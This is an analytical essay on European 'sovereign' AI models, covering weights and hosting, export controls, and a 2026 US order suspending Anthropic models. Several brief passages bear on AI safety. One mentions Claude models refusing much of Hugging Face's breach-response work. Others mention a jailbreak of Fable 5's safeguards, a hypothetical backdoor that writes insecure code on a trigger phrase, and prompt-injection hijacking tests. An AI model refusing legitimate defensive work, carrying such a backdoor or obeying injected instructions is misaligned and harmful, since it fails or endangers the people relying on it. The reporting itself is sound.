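# Sovereign AI models in Europe: cyber defence, critical infrastructure and open-weight releases

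## What makes an AI model sovereign

A sovereign AI model is one that a state or an organisation can keep using, inspect and change without permission from another state or from a supplier. Most of the strongest models are not sovereign for anyone in Europe, because a handful of firms in the United States and China make them. This dependence became a practical problem in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic, an American developer, to switch off its two most advanced models for customers everywhere (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). European governments and companies are now paying for models of their own. The best known is Mistral Large 4, a French model of about one trillion parameters that its maker released for download on 29 October 2026.

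Ministers and salespeople use "sovereign" to describe quite different things, such as a data centre on European soil, a French company or a Chinese model on a government server. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a model is and where it runs.

### Weights, inference and the API

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Its published parameter count is roughly the number of weights. The weights start out random. Developers then feed text and computer code through the model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The training program compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the one that actually follows, then adjusts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A shorter second phase trains the model to follow instructions and decline some requests, using examples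 of good answers and tasks that a program or a person can mark.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run it without the training data, the developer or an internet connection. Running a model to get answers is called inference. Software loads the weights into the chips' memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and multiplies them by the weights to produce an answer piece by piece. Inference does not change the weights, but it requires powerful hardware. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which is several times the memory of a current AI chip, so the operator has to spread them across a group of closely connected chips.

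Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive text back. The company running those computers can see the requests, decide who gets an account, and replace the model with a different version overnight. A customer who self-hosts keeps a copy of the weights on machines under its own control, which may even be air-gapped (physically disconnected from outside networks). That customer has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and has no provider to call when something breaks.

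Self-hosting is possible only if the customer can get the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, although the licence may still restrict their use. "Open source" is a stricter term, which means that anyone may use, study, modify and share the model, and that the developer has published enough of the code and enough information about the data to make this possible. Many writers ignore the difference. For example, Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, describes China as the leader in "open source" models that users anywhere can download and build into their applications, but a model that anyone can download is open-weight and not necessarily open source.

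### Control, layer by layer

Sovereign AI has no settled definition. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes two common ones. The World Economic Forum emphasises relying less on foreign technology by developing domestic capability. IBM emphasises an organisation's or nation's capacity to control its own AI technology, including the infrastructure, data, models and operations. A foreign model that a ministry downloads and runs on its own premises fits IBM's definition better, because the ministry controls nearly everything about how the model runs but adds little to domestic capability by using it.

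A third definition, in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), combines the two concerns. It describes sovereignty as the capability to govern strategically important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough operational autonomy over data, computing power, model adaptation and safety controls. This makes sovereignty a matter of degree, as does *Sovereign AI* (2025), which treats it as a function of several pillars, including data, computing infrastructure and control of models. A separate variable for openness runs from 0 for autarky to 1 for a highly networked country. The pillars depend on each other, so a country that spends heavily on models but lags in data or computing power will find it hard to control its models in practice.

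A single score would hide what a buyer most wants to know, which is who could stop the system and how. Woodward and Rogoyski avoid treating sovereignty as one condition. They look at which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost. For a model, the layers that matter are these:

- chips: who designs and makes them, and which government can block their sale;
- the data centre: who owns the machines and holds the administrator passwords;
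- training data: who chose the text, and so what the model had the chance to learn;
- weights: who has a copy;
- operation and updates: who starts and stops the model, and who decides when a new version replaces the old one;
- company ownership: who can direct the developer, or buy it;
- law: which governments can give the supplier an order that it must obey.

Ownership can change faster than policy. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) describe a market in which the US chipmaker Nvidia buys Hugging Face, the platform from which much of the world downloads open weights, and the German translation company DeepL partners with Amazon's cloud business. They think value tends to flow to US laboratories and cloud companies even when European firms succeed.

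*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes two US powers that European politicians tend to treat as one. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off access or updates through sanctions or export controls. The "long arm" is the power to make a US provider hand over data it holds abroad, under the CLOUD Act, or assist in foreign surveillance. A safeguard against one may not protect against the other. Encryption, for example, can keep stored files from a US court but offers no protection against a cut-off.

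An organisation can also have legal control of an AI system without practical control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines legal sovereignty as formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, and operational sovereignty as the ability to observe, decide and act across the infrastructure. A ministry may own a system outright but have no staff who can restart it. The paper also states that a weakness at any layer limits control of the layers above, however sound those are. That seems right, but it doesn't account for how quickly the loss of a supplier takes effect. A supplier can close an API account in minutes, while a chip embargo leaves installed chips working and causes problems when the owner next needs to replace or add to them, so the two dependences need very different safeguards.

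### Residency, autarky and open source

Data residency means that a customer's data stays in a given territory, usually the EU. It is easy to sell and check, and buyers often mistake it for sovereignty. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, distinguishes the two. It describes sovereignty as something that "goes beyond data transfers" and also concerns operational autonomy. The Commission says that three non-EU companies together hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and it worries that decisions made abroad could interrupt their services wherever the servers are.

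Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington, describes the four levels on which the proposed act grades cloud services for the public sector. Level 1, the lowest, requires infrastructure, assets and customer data to be in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited software flaws to its home authorities. Level 2 also requires the staff who operate the service to be in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider needs legal, technical and organisational measures to keep the service running and keep foreign governments away from the data. Level 3 adds EU ownership and control, with an exception for countries that the Commission has approved. Level 4 removes the exception and requires effective control over all the software components. A US company that keeps its servers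 and customer data in France could therefore meet much of level 1 and still be able to turn the service off.

Autarky, or making everything at home, is the other extreme, and hardly anyone defends it. CSET puts 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power under US control and 15 per cent under Chinese control, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. Bradford points out that even the US advantage in chips rests partly on manufacturing equipment from Japan and Europe, above all from the Dutch company ASML, and concludes that no country will be able to claim full technological sovereignty.

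European advocates of digital sovereignty mostly define it as a kind of choice. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) defines it as the ability to make meaningful choices about technology without dependencies that lock those choices in, and states that this is not an argument for isolation. *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Alemanno, 2026) defines it as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and shape their terms. These definitions are hard to apply because almost any purchase can pass as a choice. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, comes closer to a usable definition by asking at what threshold of dependence a political power loses control of its decisions. For an AI model, a practical version of that question is whether the service would still run if the supplier disappeared tomorrow, and for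 how long.

Openness is a separate matter from continued access. A defence ministry that licenses a closed model and keeps the weights on its own machines can go on using it, while an agency that uses a fully open-source model through a foreign company's API can lose access within hours. Open-source terms do make it easier to inspect and change a model, which is the rest of the definition. With the weights alone, engineers can test a model's behaviour and train it further on their own data, but they can't see what it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch unless the developer publishes the data and the code.

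### Four arrangements, tested

The table sets out the layers for four arrangements that a European public body might consider. Its entries apply if a US company runs the Paris data centre and the European open-weight model runs on the user's own machines.

| Layer | US closed model, Paris data centre | Chinese open-weight model, French ministry's servers | European open-weight model, US-designed chips | European model through a US cloud |
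|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US-designed | Probably US-designed | US-designed | US-designed |
| Data centre | US company, on French soil | Ministry | European user | US company |
| Training data | US developer's choice | Chinese developer's choice | European developer's choice | European developer's choice |
| Weights | US developer | Ministry has a copy | User has a copy | Developer, with a copy on the cloud's machines |
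| Operation and updates | US company | Ministry; new versions come from China | User; new versions come from Europe | US company operates; European developer updates |
| Ownership | US | Chinese developer | European developer | European developer, US cloud |
| Law over the supplier | US, plus EU law locally | Chinese | EU and national | US law over the cloud, EU law over the developer |

A closed US model hosted in Paris gives the customer data residency, short network delays and local protection under EU law, but very little else. The US government can order a cut-off, and the company must comply regardless of its contract. The government can also demand the customer's data. According to Chavez, Microsoft disclosed in its transparency report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over content belonging to a European business customer. The developer can also raise prices, retire a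 version the customer has tested, or make the model refuse more requests.

US cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" products, which have some value. Amazon runs a European cloud with EU-resident staff. Microsoft offers encryption with keys that the customer holds, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a government forces it to stop service. Chavez judges that such measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to contest it, but cannot prevent it. Encryption is weaker protection for AI because the model has to process requests in readable form. Confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip during processing, is reducing this weakness for inference. Google goes furthest, with a cloud that customers can disconnect entirely from outside networks. A model running on such a system would presumably keep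 running for a while after Washington ordered the service stopped, but without updates, support or a valid licence.

A Chinese open-weight model on a French ministry's own servers scores rather well on sovereignty, although it looks alarming. No foreign company sees the ministry's requests, and neither the Chinese government nor the developer can switch the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one hedge because anyone with enough computing power can run such a model independently of its developer. The computing power needed can be large, since Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

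The ministry has no control over the next version. China has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The ministry's model would then slowly become outdated. The ministry also inherits whatever the developer put into the model. Bradford notes that Chinese language models must conform to the state's censorship rules, which limit the text available for training. A hostile developer could in principle also train a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Ordinary testing might miss this, and nobody can check a trillion weights one by one. An air gap would stop the model from sending anything out, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from copying the insecure code into a live system.

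Sovereignty also depends heavily on how a government obtains the model. The Chinese company Zhipu AI sells foreign governments what it calls sovereign infrastructure, a package of Chinese models and on-site hardware. CSET observes that the buyers host their AI locally but still depend on Chinese technology. A ministry that downloads weights onto its own machines depends much less on the supplier than one that buys the package.

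A user who runs a European open-weight model on US-designed chips controls all day-to-day operations. Mistral's own data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, outside Paris, uses this arrangement and holds 13,800 Nvidia chips, by theCUBE Research's count. A hostile US administration could not recall the weights or compel a US cloud company to hand over users' requests, because no such company would hold them. But it could ban the sale of more chips and of the updates and support that go with them.

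That threat has a precedent in a rule the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, gave eighteen close allies preferential access, and capped the computing power that most others could import. Some allies were placed in the middle tier and objected. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the legal authority behind it still stands. Under such an embargo, a European operator would still get years of service from its existing machines but would have growing difficulty with anything new, especially training its next model. Europe would have some leverage in the meantime, because American chips depend on ASML's equipment.

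Ownership is the other weakness. A foreign buyer could acquire the developer and stop publishing weights. Earlier releases would stay in circulation under their original licences, so again only future versions would be lost.

A European model run through a US cloud is the arrangement most likely to mislead a buyer, because the developer and the training are European and will be advertised as such. But requests pass through an American company's machines, which exposes them to both powers that Chavez describes. The buyer also has less day-to-day control than the ministry that downloaded the Chinese model. Sanctions have already put an international court's software at risk in this way, although no American AI model was involved. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, reports said that he lost access to his Microsoft-hosted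 email. Microsoft at first told the UK Parliament that the court had made the decision. It later corrected this, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service altogether.

A customer can leave its cloud host more easily if the European model is open-weight, because it can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, provided it has chips available and staff who have practised the move. If the model is closed, the customer must wait for the developer to find another host. EU law already makes it easier to switch between cloud providers, but the Commission acknowledges that this does not by itself create European providers worth switching to.

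### How much sovereignty is enough

None of the four arrangements gives a European buyer every layer, and people disagree about which gaps to tolerate. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, published in *Le Grand Continent* in September 2026, Anu Bradford starts from the US order of 12 June and what it revealed about the drawbacks of dependence. She argues for a third way between total technological sovereignty, which she considers an illusion, and resignation to vassalage.

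Bradford's May article, which appeared before the order, makes an economic case for being selective. She thought Europe was unlikely to rival the United States or China in developing large language models, and would do better to concentrate on applications and on wide adoption in sectors where neither rival has a structural advantage. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, similarly conclude that states can realistically control inference, deployment, data and governance, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. By their figures, the cost of keeping up with the best models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. A study of 25 national strategies by the French think tank Digital New Deal is more pessimistic. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI: Europe Doomed to Manage Its Dependence* that the study found most countries structurally dependent on foreign chips, clouds and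 models, and recommended managing the dependence.

French and German leaders have more ambitious aims. In November 2025 President Macron called for sovereignty criteria in the selection of Europe's very large AI data centres and for a European preference in public purchasing, complaining that the EU alone has a "non-European preference de facto". Days after the US order, France and Germany declared at the VivaTech fair in Paris that sovereignty was the answer and should be built now, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella joined the call. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the aim was to ensure that "nobody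 has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

Taken literally, Virkkunen's standard would rule out American chips. CSET describes France's less strict approach as controlled interdependence. The state backs domestic model developers and European cloud capacity, but France still uses foreign chips and foundational technologies, mostly American. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the model itself and whether Europe must be able to train a strong one.

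A selective policy would presumably succeed if Europe could lose any one foreign supplier without losing an essential service, and if its firms and hospitals used AI widely, whoever made it. The fuller ambition is harder to achieve because it requires competitive European models, data centres under European control to run them, and public buyers who choose them. ICLE, a US law-and-economics institute, objects to judging suppliers by nationality. It would instead ask whether a supplier's home state is likely to use the supplier as a weapon against Europe, and whether the supplier could resist. That test has been harder for American firms to pass since June 2026, because the order initially made no exception for allies.

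The selective position also has a weakness. If Europe specialises in applications that call US models through an API, the kill switch applies to all of them. A selective policy therefore has to include some weights that Europeans hold and can run, even if these trail the frontier. Whether that suffices depends on how much worse the fallback is at the tasks that matter. A selective policymaker could leave a tourist office's chatbot on the American model in Paris and insist on self-hosted weights for the power grid. A minister with the fuller ambition would count the chatbot as a failure and would want the grid's model to be European as well as self-hosted.

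## Why European governments want their own models

European ministers seldom set out the case for a home-grown AI model in full. Their statements, the Commission's plans and the sales pitches of European developers add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Essential functions, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers, will come to depend on frontier models, the most capable models of the day.
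2. A foreign government or company could withdraw those models or make them worse.
3. A European model would stay available if that happened.
4. The European model would be good enough for the work.
5. No cheaper safeguard would protect Europe as well.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For instance, if Europe could protect itself more cheaply without its own models, it should do so, even if the threat of a cut-off is real. There is strong evidence that a foreign government can withdraw a model, but much weaker evidence that only a European model would help.

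### Do essential services need frontier models?

Cyber defence provides the best evidence that European governments want their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit) better than most human experts. By the start of June it had found more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web. European banks and governments run the same software. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to the model.

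Cyber defenders also have a particular reason to want the newest model, because they compete with attackers. If the attackers have a better model, they may find a flaw that the defenders' model missed. A tax office that uses AI to sort letters can manage with last year's model, because the letters don't get harder. Some security teams already use AI during emergencies. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during testing, and Hugging Face's staff used other AI models to help them respond (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

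Most other public services are predicted to depend on frontier models but don't yet. Hospitals and grid operators managed without Mythos until April, and nearly all of them still do. They also get much of the benefit indirectly. If Microsoft or Apple uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own products, a hospital in Lyon receives the fix in an ordinary update. This doesn't help with software that Europeans write for themselves, such as a bank's payment system or an army's logistics code, which no American company will check unless the owner asks. Dependence on frontier models is therefore plausible for the security of European-written software, but unproven for most of what governments do.

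### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday and gave no details of the security concern behind it.

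The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

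The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, even though the letter also covered Belgians. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power the department claimed in the letter. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. European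 buyers can take little comfort from these legal doubts, because Anthropic complied at once.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same problems, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but it says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

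Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June, that allowed "certain trusted partners" on an attached list and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5 for its other partners in the US and abroad.

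Fable 5 was also slightly worse when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. European programmers had to accept this change after talks in which no European government took part. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing.

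Sceptics can fairly call the episode mild. The models had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for any essential service to have come to rely on them, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. American users also lost access. The stated concern was security, and there was no sign of a dispute with Europe. Security teams probably lost the most. A specialist quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) said the halt would cut short an early opportunity to experiment.

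The way the government acted is more worrying than how long the cut-off lasted. It gave no notice, published no rule, and made no exception for allies. Some observers suspected that it had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. If they were right, a European hospital could lose a service over a dispute between an American company and its government. But on the day of the second letter, another American developer announced that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A long cut-off during a crisis has not happened yet, but after the June order there is little reason to think it impossible.

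### Europe's wait for Mythos

A company can also withhold a model without any order from its government. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it chose a core group of 12 US technology companies and gave access to about 40 other organisations, which it did not name. POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with the company. Only Germany's, the BSI, had opened talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had not tested the model, but its president, Claudia Plattner, said in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) that her staff had learned something about how it worked by talking to the developers.

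*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that the EU's own institutions still had no access to the model, and warned of growing dependence on American suppliers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's discussions with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer the company's new model. The week before, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

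Anthropic gave way at the end of May and offered ENISA access. On 2 June it announced that 150 more organisations, including ENISA, in about 15 countries would join Glasswing, according to CPO Magazine. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that ENISA still could not use the model until the two sides agreed on terms and on secure arrangements at the European end. The export order followed ten days later.

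When the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, selected partners had already been using the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA may use it only for defence and did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

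Washington's order was in force for less than three weeks of the five-month wait. The rest of the wait presumably came from Anthropic's caution about a dangerous model, slow bargaining and ENISA's own preparations. The episode therefore supports the claim that Europe's public-sector defenders get the best cyber models later than American companies do, and on terms that others set. This is narrower than the claim ministers usually make. Nobody has measured the damage the delay did.

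### The CLOUD Act and the International Criminal Court

European politicians often cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad, as another reason for wanting their own models. For the contents of emails and files, prosecutors generally need a warrant from a judge. A provider can ask the court to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Britain has signed one, while the EU began negotiating in 2019 and had no agreement by 2025. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

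The act gives European governments a good reason to keep sensitive work off machines that American companies control. This does not require a European model, because running a model on a ministry's own servers would protect the data equally well wherever the model was made.

Karim Khan's loss of his Microsoft email at the International Criminal Court is closer to a cut-off. President Trump authorised sanctions against the court in February 2025, and Khan was the first target. The Associated Press reported in May that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That could be true even if Microsoft did give the court an ultimatum, because the court would have kept its software by disconnecting Khan. The court has since decided to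 replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

The case shows that American sanctions can affect the daily work of an institution on European soil. But the sanctions were aimed at one person in a bitter political dispute, and the service at stake was email, which is easy to replace. Using the case as evidence about AI means assuming that the US government would treat a European ministry or hospital the same way, which is possible but a considerable step further.

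### Would a European model stay available?

Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, argues that once a model's weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He told Nolan that business continuity was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and health. Reddie, a public-policy researcher at Berkeley, says open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions because nobody can contain a file once people all over the world have copied it.

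A developer's nationality matters little, however, because the protection comes from holding the weights. If a French company kept its weights private and served customers through an API, a French minister could in principle close that API as quickly as Lutnick closed Fable 5. Polish and Greek officials may regard France as friendly, but it has its own arms industry and elections, so its interests and policies could diverge from theirs. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions critics elsewhere in the EU who think a continent should not base its plans on one national champion. European models therefore protect users who have already downloaded the weights and can run them, but give less assurance of access to the next version.

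### Would it be good enough?

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, says that his company's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* shows that he was promoting Mistral's alternative when he made the claim. Anthropic's tests in June partly support him, since Kimi K2.7 found everything in the Amazon report, but those flaws were relatively simple. The models differ more clearly on harder work. Mistral reports that its new model, Mistral Large 4, scores 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

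Whether that is enough depends on how the model is used. As an emergency fallback during a three-week outage, a European model only has to beat the other models still available, which in June included Opus 4.8. A defender who relied on it permanently, against attackers with the best models, would need it to be much more capable. UK AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That model was Chinese, so although the finding shows that open-weight developers can stay fairly close to the frontier, a European developer still has to show that it can.

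### Cheaper safeguards

A European government could sign contracts with several suppliers, negotiate guaranteed access as an ally, or download the weights of Chinese models. All three cost far less than training a frontier model.

ENISA has received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Having more than one supplier protects ENISA well if one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses interest in Europe. It also improves ENISA's bargaining position, as OpenAI's timely offer in the spring suggests. It offers much less protection against the US government, because the Commerce Secretary could send instructions to both companies at once.

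Allies could in principle deal with that by negotiating a standing exemption from export controls, or a promise of notice before a cut-off. In July, the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a modest step, a "blueprint" to help public and private organisations get access to advanced models on clear terms. The plan includes a secure platform where operators in energy, health or finance can test AI. This guidance does not bind the US government. The record so far is also discouraging, because Britain works more closely with American developers than Brussels does and still had to do without Mythos 5.1. An agreement would nevertheless be cheap, and it is the only one of these options that would keep Europeans on the best models while it held.

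Self-hosted Chinese weights are the most serious rival to a European model, because no foreign government can switch them off. In July, Hugging Face's staff switched to self-hosted open weights from the Chinese company Z.ai after Claude models refused much of the work on the breach. In its July plan, the Commission also tells organisations to start using available AI, "including through open-source models", to find and fix flaws. The Commission does not say in the press release that the models should be European.

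The most detailed public tests of these models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as a European ministry would. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its installation worked. It then compared the model with American ones running without outer safeguards, such as screening classifiers, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

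| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

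In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, plus the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score is the share of 16 possible milestones that the model reaches across all of them. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench is private, so developers cannot train their models on its answers. The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on the familiar science questions but fall well behind on PortBench and the cyber tests. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability.

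Later Chinese models have improved on this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. Nobody was defending the network, so real attacks would be harder. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company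 would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

A buyer also needs to know whether a model can be trusted with email, because an agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more prone to such hijacking than the best American ones. GLM-5.2 did much better when CAISI tested it in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, although tailor-made attacks broke it sooner than they broke the closed American models. Political censorship varies with the language. On CAISI's measure, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, followed about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish. Such censorship is unlikely to matter when the model is searching for bugs,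 but it could if a ministry used the model to brief diplomats.

CAISI is an interested party because it belongs to the department that issued the June order, and its parent agency describes it as a key element in efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Some of its methods guard against bias. For example, it committed to a set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing any results. UK AISI's separate estimate of the gap is broadly similar. The lack of a comparison with European models matters more to a European buyer than CAISI's possible bias. The recent CAISI publications that NIST lists cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but no European developer.

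These results weaken the claim that nothing cheaper would do. A government that wants a fallback for the next cut-off could store a strong Chinese model now and pay only for the machines to run it. Stock replies that China may restrict future models and that a developer could have tampered with the weights. Tampering matters most in places such as a power grid's control room or a defence ministry. A European model has a real advantage for those uses and for a supply of new versions over many years, but a much smaller one for a city council or an ordinary company.

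### Security and industrial motives

The cut-off dominated two gatherings in France that June: the summit of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, at Evian, and the VivaTech fair in Paris, which expected more than 180,000 visitors. According to Stanciuc, policymakers and executives worried beforehand about American AI and the scarcity of credible European alternatives. The order was still in force on 17 June, when Lutnick attended President Trump's news conference at Evian.

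France and Germany's call for sovereignty at VivaTech combines a security motive with an industrial one. A government concerned only with security wants its services to keep running, whoever profits, and would accept Chinese weights on its own servers or a reliable treaty with Washington if either worked. A government with an industrial motive wants European companies to earn the money, employ the researchers and pay the taxes, even if no foreign supplier ever cuts off access. The June order is good evidence for the security motive but has no direct bearing on whether Europe should have a larger AI industry.

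Officials often make security and commercial arguments together. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued in April that access to Mythos should extend beyond a few big American companies. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting both to prevent misuse of the technology and "to avoid competitive distortions". The Commission's July cybersecurity plan includes a competition to help the European market grow and mentions public equity funding that could attract private investors to European AI. Mensch advised the French army not to let Mythos scan its code, arguing that the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. He may well be right, but following his advice would also help his company, Mistral, by keeping the army available as a large customer.

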